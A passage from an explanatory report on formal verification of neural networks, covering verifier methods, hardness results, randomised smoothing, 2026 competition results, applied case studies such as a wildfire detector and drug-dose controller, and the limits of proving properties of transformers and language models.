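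Its successor, Marabou, uses branch and bound. Elsaleh and colleagues extended it to record the branches it rules out. In the example, the search for y > 2.5 establishes that h₁ cannot be inactive in any counterexample. This remains true if the next question is about y > 2.7 or a smaller square of inputs, so the verifier can skip the branch where h₁ is inactive. Engineers often ask long series of such questions, for instance to find the largest distance at which a classifier is robust. Reusing the recorded branches made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast on these series.

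### What "unknown" means

All the methods so far are sound, at least in exact arithmetic, because their upper bounds may be too high but are never too low. They differ in completeness.

| Method | Upper bound on y | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≤ 2.5 | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | Proved | Unknown | No |
| Branch and bound, with all the splits it needs | 2 | Proved | Proved | Yes |
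| Mixed-integer programming or Reluplex | 2 | Proved | Proved | Yes |

Branch and bound is complete because a network has a finite number of units. In the worst case, the verifier splits all of them, and linear programming then settles each case exactly.

An incomplete method returns "unknown" when its bound is too loose to settle a claim, whether the claim is true or false. For example, linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 on y, so it returns "unknown" for both the true claim that y ≤ 2.5 and the false claim that y ≤ 1.5. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2, which refutes the false claim.

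Complete verifiers also fail to answer in practice, because people set time limits and a proof about a large network can take far longer.

### Why the worst case is so hard

A network with n ReLU units has 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. The example has four patterns. Each of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 units and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

Probably no method can always avoid this explosion, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" quickly, meaning in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one. As Bollig explains, proving that no counterexample exists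 belongs to a mirror-image class and is coNP-complete, though many writers call both problems NP-complete.

The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3SAT, each clause lists three conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and the aim is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause has at least one condition that holds. Bollig's version represents true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause "A or B or C", the network computes

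1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 0 if all three variables are false and 1 otherwise. For "not A", it uses 1 − a in place of a. The network then adds up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is satisfied.

This leaves a loophole, because the inputs to a network can be fractions. Bollig closes it with an extra output for each input r:

ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

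This is zero only when r is 0 or 1, so the specification requires it to be zero. The network can now reach the full total exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3SAT puzzle too.

Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in it. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. They had not shown that a suitable input could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active, which leaves only a linear program to solve. They also repaired the proof that the problem is NP-hard, so the NP-completeness result still holds.

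Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for deep networks only four units wide, with a single input between 0 and 1. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's maximum to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. CROWN is fast only because its bounds are not guaranteed to be close to the true values.

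The hard networks in the puzzle construction have weights that line up exactly, but Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, built networks that don't become easy to verify when a little random noise is added to their weights. The gap between their outputs for solvable and unsolvable puzzles grows in proportion to the number of clauses, so noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight almost never changes the answer. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. By contrast, a little noise does make the worst cases of the simplex algorithm easy, which explains why it is so fast in practice. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

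### Why real questions are often easier

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks and specifications of a given size. Engineers usually ask about much easier ones. One reason is that local robustness questions concern small input regions, in which many units may never switch. In the example, if x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both always positive. Both units therefore stay active, y is exactly 2x₁, and the proof needs no case split.

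Fixing a few units can also fix others. Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds fixed all the rest. Proving the "clear of conflict" specification described earlier took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks. That is a lot of computing, but far less than checking 10^90 patterns per network would take.

Having few inputs also helps, because most of the 2ⁿ patterns then never occur. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches along a straight line in the plane, so 300 units divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions. A verifier could check them all. In general, Froese and colleagues show that with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units each, the number of regions grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). Because d is in the exponent, this limit is of little use for photographs, which have many inputs. Froese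 and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case than checking the regions one by one, assuming that problems like 3SAT take exponential time.

An engineer cannot use any of this to predict how long a particular proof will take. Proof times for two networks of the same size can differ enormously, depending on how many units switch inside the region and how loose the first bounds are.

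### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), builds a new classifier g from any classifier f without analysing the network's units. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise has standard deviation σ and is drawn separately for each input value.

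Random tests give little information about the worst case of f, but much more about g. Moving the image slightly also moves its cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. If f gave the same answer on nearly all of the old cloud, it must give that answer on most of the new one, however strangely f behaves elsewhere.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into an exact guarantee. Let pA be a lower limit on the probability that f gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and let pB be an upper limit on the probability of any other answer. Then g gives the same answer for every image closer than

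R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that give the top answer on at least 99% of the cloud, the one most affected by a given shift has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For this classifier, moving the image a distance t lowers the probability of the top answer to Φ(2.33 − t/σ). The top answer keeps its majority until t reaches 2.33σ, which is again about 1.16. Because such a classifier could exist, these probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

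The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen and colleagues note that when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel across its full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so a company that certified g and then installed the original classifier f to save time would have no guarantee. The guarantee also covers only one property, that the answer stays the same, so it couldn't be used to prove a claim such as y ≤ 2.5.

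It also comes with a confidence level, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so g's owner has to estimate it by sampling. Suppose the owner guesses from a first batch of noisy copies that the answer is "dog", and f then classifies 688 fresh copies in a row as "dog". If the true probability were below 0.99, such a run would happen less than once in a thousand times, so the owner can state a radius of 1.16 with 99.9% confidence. More samples can raise the confidence but never to 100%, and if someone certifies thousands of images this way, a few of the certificates may be wrong. g's answers in use are also estimates from a limited number of copies, with their own small chance of error.

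In return, the method needs no assumptions about f, including how many units it has or whether they are ReLUs, so it works on networks far too large for branch and bound. The main drawback is lower accuracy. More noise can give a larger radius, but f then has to classify much noisier images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues got 67% of unaltered images right with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

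## What has been proved about trained networks, and how large were they?

The best-known proofs about trained networks concern the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases). Researchers usually check ten properties, the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

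The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per question, and three verifiers answered all 186 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, usually needed one or two seconds for a proof and a third of a second for a counterexample. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware, since all three ran on graphics processors.

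The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. Each failure is a specific encounter in which a network's scores violate the property. This doesn't mean the aircraft would collide, because that depends on what both aircraft do over the next minute, and these proofs cover only one piece of advice at a time.

The organisers also set 50 newer questions about ACAS Xu networks, called "monotonic", which suggests that an output should only rise or only fall as an input grows. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50, although the same family of networks meets three-quarters of another set of requirements.

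### The 2026 competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, each a set of related questions. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Time limits ran from 20 seconds per question to an average of 20 minutes.

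α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the questions, Vibecheck 92% and PyRAT 79%. Vibecheck is unusual because its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI write it. They used Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, for two months, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

These percentages measure progress on a chosen set of problems and are a poor guide to how many networks in use could be verified. Almost a third of the questions come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%. The participants also propose most of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count, so the questions tend to be ones that somebody hopes to answer.

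Some of the selection works the other way, by removing easy questions. The organisers entered a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation without branching. It answered 46% of the questions but proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet photographs, because the proposers had already removed most of the questions that such a method could settle.

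The results of α,β-CROWN on nine of the benchmarks show how little the size of a network predicts:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
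| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN had no trouble with the largest network, VGG-16, but left more than a third of the questions about two tiny transformers unanswered. Transformers are the type of network used in today's language models. These two have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification easier. They classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

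The traffic-sign networks have weights rounded to +1 or −1, which suits small, low-power computers. The most accurate of them recognises 96% of German test signs. No verifier in the competition proved any of the 45 robustness properties tested on them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

### Wrong answers

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one verifier reports a proof and another produces a valid counterexample, the reported proof is wrong. But a false "proved" result still gets full marks if nobody finds a counterexample.

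SobolBox, for example, looks for violations by sampling, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 "proved" answers and penalised it only twice.

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the next best verifier reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "proved" might have scored just as well, so we can't tell from the competition whether ACT's result is a real advance.

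Ladner and colleagues list the answers they counted as wrong, including counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply. Agate had 955, which its author blames largely on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. Apart from Vibecheck, the tools with none were PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v.

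Two benchmarks make false proofs easier to catch. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, using a construction similar to the one that shows verification is NP-hard. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's team proposed SoundnessBench, and the tool's one wrong answer was on that benchmark.

Rounding causes a subtler kind of disagreement. After the 2025 contest, VNN-COMP's organisers told participants that some inputs were counterexamples on one machine but not on another. In 2026 they ran every claimed counterexample on a single version of the same software. A counterexample that missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers eventually want to require certificates for claims that no counterexample exists.

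### The cost in accuracy

The usual measure for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured it for six networks that he describes as state of the art. He ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

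| Images | Permitted change to each colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps of 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step of 255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
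| TinyImageNet | 1 step of 255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training a network for provable robustness lowers its accuracy, and a verifier can then certify its answers for only some images. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and networks trained purely for accuracy have long exceeded 95% on it. Training for provable robustness to changes of two steps lowers that to about 84%, and a verifier can certify the answer for only 66% of the images. A network trained for changes of eight steps, which are still small to the eye, gets barely more than half of the unaltered images right. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker on the object or a shift of the whole picture.

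The wide network seems to do worse than the standard one at two steps, but this may be due to verifier timeouts. If the verifier runs out of time on an image, the image doesn't count as certified, even if the network is robust there. If both networks were robust on every image that timed out, the wide one would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Kaulen considers the computing time needed for verification a major bottleneck, since better training is of limited use if the resulting guarantees take too long to establish.

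### A wildfire detector

Robustness to small pixel changes is easy to specify, but buyers usually care more about other properties. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) worked with the defence company Elbit Systems to study properties of an airborne wildfire detector. One network picks out suspicious regions in infrared images. A second network, with 92,481 parameters, compares two successive frames of a region, each 25 by 25 pixels, and gives a score. The system raises an alert if the score is high enough.

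The first property is that a stronger fire signal should not lower the score. To check it, the researchers took 2,011 recorded backgrounds without fires and added a simulated fire to the second frame of each. They put a layer in front of the network to multiply the fire's brightness by a number s. Only s varies, so the 1,250 inputs become one. They then checked whether any s between 1 and 2 gives a lower score than s = 1.

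α,β-CROWN answered every question within five minutes. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds (56%) and found counterexamples for the other 877 (44%). That is a bad result for such a reasonable requirement, though a counterexample isn't necessarily a missed fire, because the lower score may still be high enough to raise an alert. The proofs are also a little weaker than they sound. They compare each brightness only with the starting one, so the score could rise up to s = 1.5 and then fall part of the way back.

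The second property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the sensor's optics spread its light over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in a way that varies between sensors. The researchers wanted to prove that the score stays above the alert threshold for every position of the fire within the central pixel, every plausible amount of blur and every brightness in the working range. This gives four inputs, two of them for position.

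Verification was much harder. With a graphics processor and four hours per question, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 548 backgrounds, found counterexamples for 212 and timed out on 1,251. An average proof took more than two hours, an average counterexample 44 seconds. (The paper also gives the number of blur questions as 1,698, but its results add up to 2,011.)

α,β-CROWN couldn't handle the manufacturer's formula for blur, so the researchers trained another network, with 18,521 parameters, to approximate it and used that network in the blur proofs. Its errors on test data were smaller than the sensor's noise, but nobody has yet verified that they always are. Refaeli and colleagues add that industrial networks are often larger than this one.

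Engineers study which backgrounds cause the failures and use the results to choose new training data. Each proof covers only the recorded background and simulated fire for which α,β-CROWN produced it.

### A limit on drug doses

All the proofs so far are about a single output. A network that controls something acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proved that a network choosing doses of the antibiotic vancomycin will never raise the drug's concentration in the blood above a safe limit, however many doses it gives. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys. The network's inputs are the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and about 9,000 parameters, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has.

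The proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings, which here is the patient's body. Sirman and colleagues use a standard simple model that treats the body as one container. The patient absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and clears it at rate kₑ, and V is the volume that the drug spreads through. The concentration from one dose rises to a peak at time

t\* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ)

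and then falls. The height of the peak is the dose multiplied by m, where m = e^(−kₑt\*)/V. With illustrative rates of 1 and 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours, when 77% of the dose is in the blood.

If c is the concentration when the network chooses a dose f(c), and L is the safe limit, the requirement is

c + m · f(c) ≤ L

The exponentials are all inside the constant m, so the condition is linear in the network's input and output, and an ordinary verifier can check it. The researchers checked it with Marabou for adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts in a stated range.

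The researchers extended the result from one dose to any number of doses with a proof by induction, which they wrote in the proof assistant Rocq. Doses must be at least t\* apart, so when the network sets a new dose, the drug from every earlier dose is past its peak and falling. From then on, the earlier doses can add at most c and the new dose at most L − c, so the total stays within L. The same argument applies to the next dose.

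Verifiers cannot check properties over unlimited time. This method avoids that limit because a linear condition on a single dose implies the long-term property. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that many systems have no such condition.

The guarantee also covers only overdoses. A network that gave every patient a trace of the drug would satisfy it, even though the patients might die of their infections. The researchers wanted to demonstrate the method, so they trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats anyone. Their model of the body is also simplified. It assumes patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections.

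Vehicle, the program that connects the two halves of the proof, passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an assumption, without a certificate, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the theorem.

### Cars and aircraft in simulation

For most control systems, nobody has found such a condition, so researchers calculate step by step where the system can go. Each step starts from a set of possible states and computes a set that is certain to contain all the next ones but is slightly larger than necessary. The excess grows with each step, just as interval bounds loosen with each layer, until the set overlaps the unsafe region even if the real system never goes there.

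Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* by combining forward and backward calculations. For most of the period, FABRIC calculates forward from the starting states to find the sets of states the system could reach. For the last few steps, it calculates backward from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to one. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe region, and the last of them doesn't overlap the backward sets, the system is safe for the whole period.

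To prove that a system reaches its goal, FABRIC needs a backward set that contains only states certain to reach the goal, even if it leaves out some such states. It then checks that the last forward set lies entirely inside the backward set.

The researchers tested three simulated systems: a cart, a car with four state variables and an aircraft with six. For each, they trained controllers with half as many units as in an established benchmark, the same number and twice as many. They split the car's 50 steps into 47 forward and three backward, because backward steps take more computation. They report that their backward calculations significantly outperform earlier methods and that combining the two directions improves on forward calculation alone. In the aircraft tests, they ran the two older backward tools at a coarser setting because both would otherwise have timed out.

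Unlike the Vancomycert theorem, these proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. They apply only to plain ReLU controllers, and they require equations for the vehicle's motion and limits on any disturbances. They are useful evidence about a controller design, but they don't cover a gust stronger than the stated limit.

### Which kinds of network can verifiers handle?

Verifiers now handle many types of network besides plain ReLU networks. NNV3, the latest version of a tool from Vanderbilt University, supports networks that classify images and video, label every pixel in an image, process sequences or work on graphs such as road maps. It can also check fairness properties and the effect of small changes to a network's weights.

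A tool may accept a network but still be unable to answer questions about it. NNV answered 59% of the questions in the regular track of the 2026 competition and none of the 200 about transformers. For larger networks, it also offers conformal prediction, which scales better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Why a parameter count misleads

Sirman and colleagues write that Marabou can handle networks of up to 68 million nodes, citing Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. That figure is probably the number of parameters, not nodes. The largest network in the 2026 competition's cGAN benchmark has 68 million parameters, and networks usually have far fewer nodes, or units, than parameters.

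The cGAN questions are also narrow. The network generates an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimates the distance from that image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance as that distance and four numbers controlling the rest of the scene vary within small ranges. A network's presence in a benchmark also shows only that the organisers set questions about it, and Marabou may not have answered them. The figure is therefore not evidence that Marabou can verify networks of that size in general.

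Even a correct parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because it doesn't show how many units can switch state. The wildfire detector's first layer has only 1,216 parameters but computes 33,856 values, because it applies the same weights across the whole image. A later layer has 16,640 parameters and computes 256 values. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of those are zero, and the networks have only two inputs.

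The size of the input region matters at least as much as the size of the network. In a benchmark called MetaRoom, α,β-CROWN answered 99 of 100 questions about networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera in those questions moves by only around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Some of the questions about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, let only one pixel change, so proofs about it can be easier than its size suggests.

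Even a very small network can be hard to verify, depending on the property. One benchmark tests whether a controller for a simulated drone is stable. Its network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, but the property must hold throughout a region of possible states, not just near one example. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, while PyRAT and NNV found a few counterexamples but did not prove the property in any case.

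Training also has a large effect on what can be proved. The networks in the certified-accuracy table come from certified training, which calculates bounds like a verifier's during training and penalises the network if they are too loose. This tends to make networks more robust and easier to verify. Engineers who want a proof therefore do best to plan for it before training, since a verifier may be unable to prove anything useful about a network of the same size trained only for accuracy.

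ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, can make a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It rewrites the network so that more of its units can switch state within the input region. In a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 problems, while NNV solved fewer than half.

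## What can be proved about large language models?

Nobody has proved that a large language model will never give a harmful or false answer, and current methods are far from doing so. Researchers have proved much narrower claims, for example that a small transformer still rates a film review as positive when the numbers representing one word change slightly.

A language model is a transformer that reads a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Like the networks in the last section, it computes a fixed function, so proofs about it are possible in principle.

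### Text has no tiny changes

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to check one by one. With photographs, a verifier can instead enclose a huge number of images in one continuous region, because slightly changing a pixel's brightness still produces a valid image. Tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't be changed by a similarly small amount.

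A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and a verifier can enclose a region of these vectors. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, each vector has 768 numbers. Almost every point in such a region corresponds to no token. A small region around one token's vector may contain no other token's vector. A region large enough to hold the vectors for a list of synonyms also contains every point between them, so a proof can fail because of a point that no typed text could produce.

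### Attention multiplies uncertain numbers

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, which keeps the formulas linear between ReLUs. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. The model computes a "query" and a "key" from each token, and the score between two tokens is a sum of products of one token's query numbers and the other's key numbers.

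Take one such product, qk, with q and k both between −1 and 1. Two linear upper bounds are

qk ≤ 1 + q − k

qk ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, while the first bound gives 3 and the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is again −1, but the first bound gives −1 and the second gives 3. At q = k = 0, both bounds give 1, though the product is 0. Each attention score in GPT-2 small is a sum of 64 such products, so these errors accumulate.

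*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reduces the error by combining the two bounds. The minimum of the two is always the better choice, but it isn't linear. It equals the first bound minus ReLU(first − second), so a verifier can replace that ReLU with a straight line and adjust the slope, much as α,β-CROWN does for ordinary units.

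The next step, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. Changing one token's score therefore changes every weight. For example, if a verifier has found that three weights lie between 0.45 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.3, then the first and third take up at least 0.65 of the total. The second can't exceed 0.35, so it must be smaller than the first. A verifier that uses only the separate ranges can't prove this, because the ranges for the first two weights overlap.

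*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the softmax problem exactly. Given a separate range for each score, its method finds the lowest possible value of any weighted sum of the attention weights. For K tokens, it checks only K + 1 of the 2^K combinations of extreme scores. The paper also proves that no sound method can get a better bound from those ranges alone. Even so, on artificial attention problems the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5% with 8, under 1% with 16 and none with 32 or more. To do better, a verifier needs information that separate ranges leave out, such as how the scores vary together.

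### Size, repetition and meaning

Size alone doesn't rule out a proof, since α,β-CROWN has verified properties of an image network slightly larger than GPT-2 small. But the errors a verifier makes in approximating attention grow as it works through the layers, and methods that keep track of how the numbers vary together need far more computation as the vectors get longer. Today's leading models are also much larger than GPT-2.

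A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A proof about the next token after a prompt therefore covers only the first token of the answer. To cover a whole answer, a verifier would have to account for every possible continuation, and there are as many possible 20-token answers as 20-token prompts.

Chatbots also usually choose tokens at random, using the model's probabilities. In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every text has some chance of appearing, so a claim that the model never writes a particular sentence is false. At most, one could prove that the probability is very small.

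Even a perfect verifier would need a specification, and "true" and "harmful" are as hard to reduce to a formula as "helpful". Truth depends on the world, and harm depends partly on who reads the text and what they do with it. Engineers could train a second network to recognise harmful text and use its judgements as the definition, but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

### From film reviews to GPT-2

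Because of these obstacles, most proofs about text concern robustness. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained text classifiers whose answers they could prove robust to synonym replacements or character changes. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) covered replacing words with synonyms from a list, in a one-layer transformer that read at most 32 tokens.

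More recent work uses larger models, though they are still small by current standards. Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, including versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. They looked for the largest change to one word's vector that they could prove would not alter the model's verdict. On the six-layer models, their method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method could. These models sort reviews into positive and negative but don't write text. The researchers describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

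In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved results about the final output of GPT-2 small. They checked whether the model's most likely next token could change if every number in every token's vector moved by up to 0.002. For 45 of 50 prompts, they certified that none of the other 19 leading candidates could overtake that token. When they included all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, they could certify this for only 20 prompts.

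There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the calculation relies on a bound that has not been proven. The researchers estimated it by sampling and then doubled it for safety, and their attacks on the certified cases found no counterexample. Second, the region is very small. By their measurements, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains no text except the original prompt, and a user can find the model's prediction for that prompt by running it.

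The same researchers also studied individual attention heads, the units that each compute one set of attention weights. They asked whether the token with the largest weight would stay the same when the vectors moved by up to 0.001:

| Model and layer | Certified | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer | 27.1% | 62.5% |
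| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 13.5% | 83.1% |

In the first layer, the method certifies nearly every case that an attack couldn't break. The gap between the cases it certifies and those that withstand attack is much wider in later layers and in the larger model, which has 355 million parameters and required about 45 minutes of computation per prompt. The third-layer figures come from a single prompt, and all results beyond the first layer rely on sampled estimates.

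Changes to actual words are harder to handle. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) enclosed each word's synonyms in a region and combined the regions for the whole sentence. Verifiers can't yet carry such a region through all of GPT-2, so they ran sample sentences through the model, built a new region from the results at each layer, and verified the layers separately.

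Better verifiers would solve only part of the problem, because the property often doesn't hold. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. This may not be a fault, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation. Robustness is a much better requirement for sentiment classification, where a synonym shouldn't change the result.

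### Compact proofs

A different approach uses an understanding of how a model works to prove something about its accuracy across all possible inputs, not just those near one example. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach with transformers small enough to understand in detail. Each has one layer and one attention head, and has to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

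There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but it is slow. To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the weight the attention head gives it by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

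This structure lets a proof cover many inputs at once. Attention produces a weighted average, so in the input 5, 17, 40, 12, mixing 5 and 17 can't make the output worse than the worse of the two would alone. If the model is right on simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 17, 17, 40, 12, in every order of the first three numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

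An even shorter proof uses the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input. The proof keeps the main pattern and assumes the worst about everything left over. Averaged over 151 trained models, the results were:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
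| Check only the simpler inputs | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the attention pattern | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows, but the guarantee gets weaker because the shorter proofs leave more room for the worst case. A mistaken explanation can produce a poor guarantee but not a false one, since the calculation gives a valid lower limit on accuracy for any weights. The limit therefore also measures how good the explanation is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives an example from networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, as one adds hours on a clock. For the same network, one explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy and a weaker one guaranteed 0%.

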